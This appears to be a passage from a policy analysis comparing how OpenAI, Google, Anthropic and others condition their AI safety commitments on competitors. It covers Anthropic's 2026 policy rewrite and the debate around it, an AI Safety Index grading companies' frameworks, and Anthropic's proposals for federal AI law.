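OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies to all its tracked categories, including biological weapons. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, it must announce the change, "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and share information showing that its own safeguards are still more protective. These conditions prevent companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but the others could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

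OpenAI must also judge that the change does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards creates a 10% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. OpenAI might decide that this increase is not meaningful. If five companies reasoned the same way and each added half a point, the total increase would be 2.5 points.

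Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The baseline risk from other companies' models is one of the ordinary factors its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether safeguards are good enough for a release. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much weight it gave this factor.

Google says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a company with poor security, better security at Google does little to stop an attack. Google may therefore accept security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. The point about theft is reasonable, but if every company matches the others, none has to improve its security first.

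Anthropic's clause mostly describes when it would do more. It has three scenarios, which date from the February 2026 rewrite:

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
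2. Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It then delays as needed until its own measures are at least as good.
3. A competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It then makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay.

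These scenarios leave out the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in such a race, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios do not cover.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it has firm evidence about a rival, so it must keep them if it cannot tell what the rival has done. Anthropic may instead go ahead when it is uncertain, because it must delay only if it has firm evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

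For known chemical and biological weapons, however, Anthropic promises to keep its current level of protection whatever its competitors do, while OpenAI could lower its own. Both companies give these weapons high priority, so priority alone does not determine whether a promise is unconditional.

### The debate over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic justified its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company has reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. It argued that a company that paused alone would let careless rivals set the pace of development and would lose its ability to do safety research.

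Anthropic had hoped that its first policy would make this problem easier to solve. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, this mostly failed. Test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action, and the US federal government prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It could have defined them so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

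GovAI's researchers give another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This explanation gets some support from November 2026, when Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met. It may have found this easier because the declaration did not force it to stop anything.

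The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version's exception was broader. Zvi quotes a clause under which Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

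Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker promises and will do more if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the stricter promise before competition had forced it to.

Zvi accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance if it did not intend to keep its old promises. But he argues that it still broke promises people relied on, which makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Oliver Habryka, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, but he would still hold the company accountable for abandoning it.

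GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The researchers thought an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new Risk Reports. If Anthropic continues partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe in the report the competition and its own efforts to get regulation, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. But the researchers worried that other companies would weaken their promises without offering similar transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

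The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is largely fair, because the company had described its policy as a public commitment and given the exceptions much less prominence. The collective action problem is also real, but it better explains why Anthropic wanted to change the promise than why the company made it sound so firm.

If competition were the only obstacle, companies should accept stricter terms when their main rivals sign too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, yet it has no thresholds and no promise to stop. The companies could still point to competition from Chinese developers, who were not part of it. Even so, the five could have agreed on a shared threshold for biological weapons but did not, although each already had one in some form.

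### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". It quotes reviewers who called this a "moving goalpost" and said Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas closest to their expertise, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework.

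The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral sponsor, because it campaigns against the development of superintelligence. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit that development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This indicator counts towards the grade for information sharing, so it does not directly affect the grades for safety frameworks. But the institute also chose the experts, prepared the evidence they saw, and keeps the grades each expert gave confidential.

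The finding on pauses is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own documents support it, than for Google DeepMind and Meta. For those two, the index's main findings report the reviewers' judgment without quoting the old and new wording side by side. The index also credits Meta with provisions on loss of control, a risk missing from METR's list of what Meta's framework covered in December 2025, so Meta may have added a risk to its framework while weakening its promise to stop.

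The index also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None offered to stop first. The proposals left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

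### What Anthropic asks of the law

If competition prevents a company from promising more, a law that binds its competitors should help. GovAI researchers argued in early 2026 that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should press harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) did so in June, when it published *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for US federal law.

The law would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The list is broader than the examples in Anthropic's December 2025 proposal, which did not mention cyberattacks. It still omits manipulation, discrimination,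 and chemical weapons, the last of which Anthropic's own policy covers.

In some respects Anthropic asks for rules that go beyond its own promises.

| Subject | Anthropic's own policy, version 3.4 | Its proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Developers must test for them and publish results |
| Outside review | Required for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, or if its Trust asks | Regular evaluation of all four risks |
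| Risk reports | Every three to six months | At least every six months |
| Dangerous models | Anthropic decides whether the benefits justify the risk | A government agency might be able to block them |
| False statements and missed duties | Mostly internal consequences | Fines that rise with global revenue |

The public version of each proposed report would also have to let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they had seen all the evidence. This standard is demanding, and Anthropic's August 2026 report arguably failed it, because the private version put the company much closer to its automated research threshold than the public version suggested.

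The most important difference is that, under one option, the agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a developer's own assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers this as one of several approaches and suggests that lawmakers might start with a lighter one. It also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court and preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

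Anthropic therefore wants the law to require some things it will not promise alone, especially regular outside scrutiny. But its proposed law would require less than the company recommends to the industry. Developers would not have to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely before they train or release a model, or reach the fourth RAND security level. If these measures are necessary and only collective action can achieve them, a law would be an obvious place to require them. Anthropic may have left them out because it thought Congress would reject them or because they are still too vague to enforce.

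The proposal's list of risks also shows how a company's priorities can spread into law. The proposal names automated AI research as a separate risk, which neither the EU Code nor California's law does. A legislator who copied the list would cover the dangers that Anthropic considers most severe, but would leave out a risk that Anthropic has agreed to assess in Europe. Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if it passes strong federal rules, and only on the specific subjects those rules cover. States could therefore still make their own laws on discrimination or manipulation, which would partly make up for the omission.

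A federal law would also leave many foreign competitors free to continue, so it would solve only part of the problem Anthropic describes. OpenAI has called for international standards for a similar reason. It thinks they could help solve collective action problems and establish "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such definitions would make it easier to write a firm clause on a risk that few companies track, because signatories would not have to invent the tests themselves. Someone would still have to pay for the underlying research, and companies have so far spent most on the risks they already prioritise.
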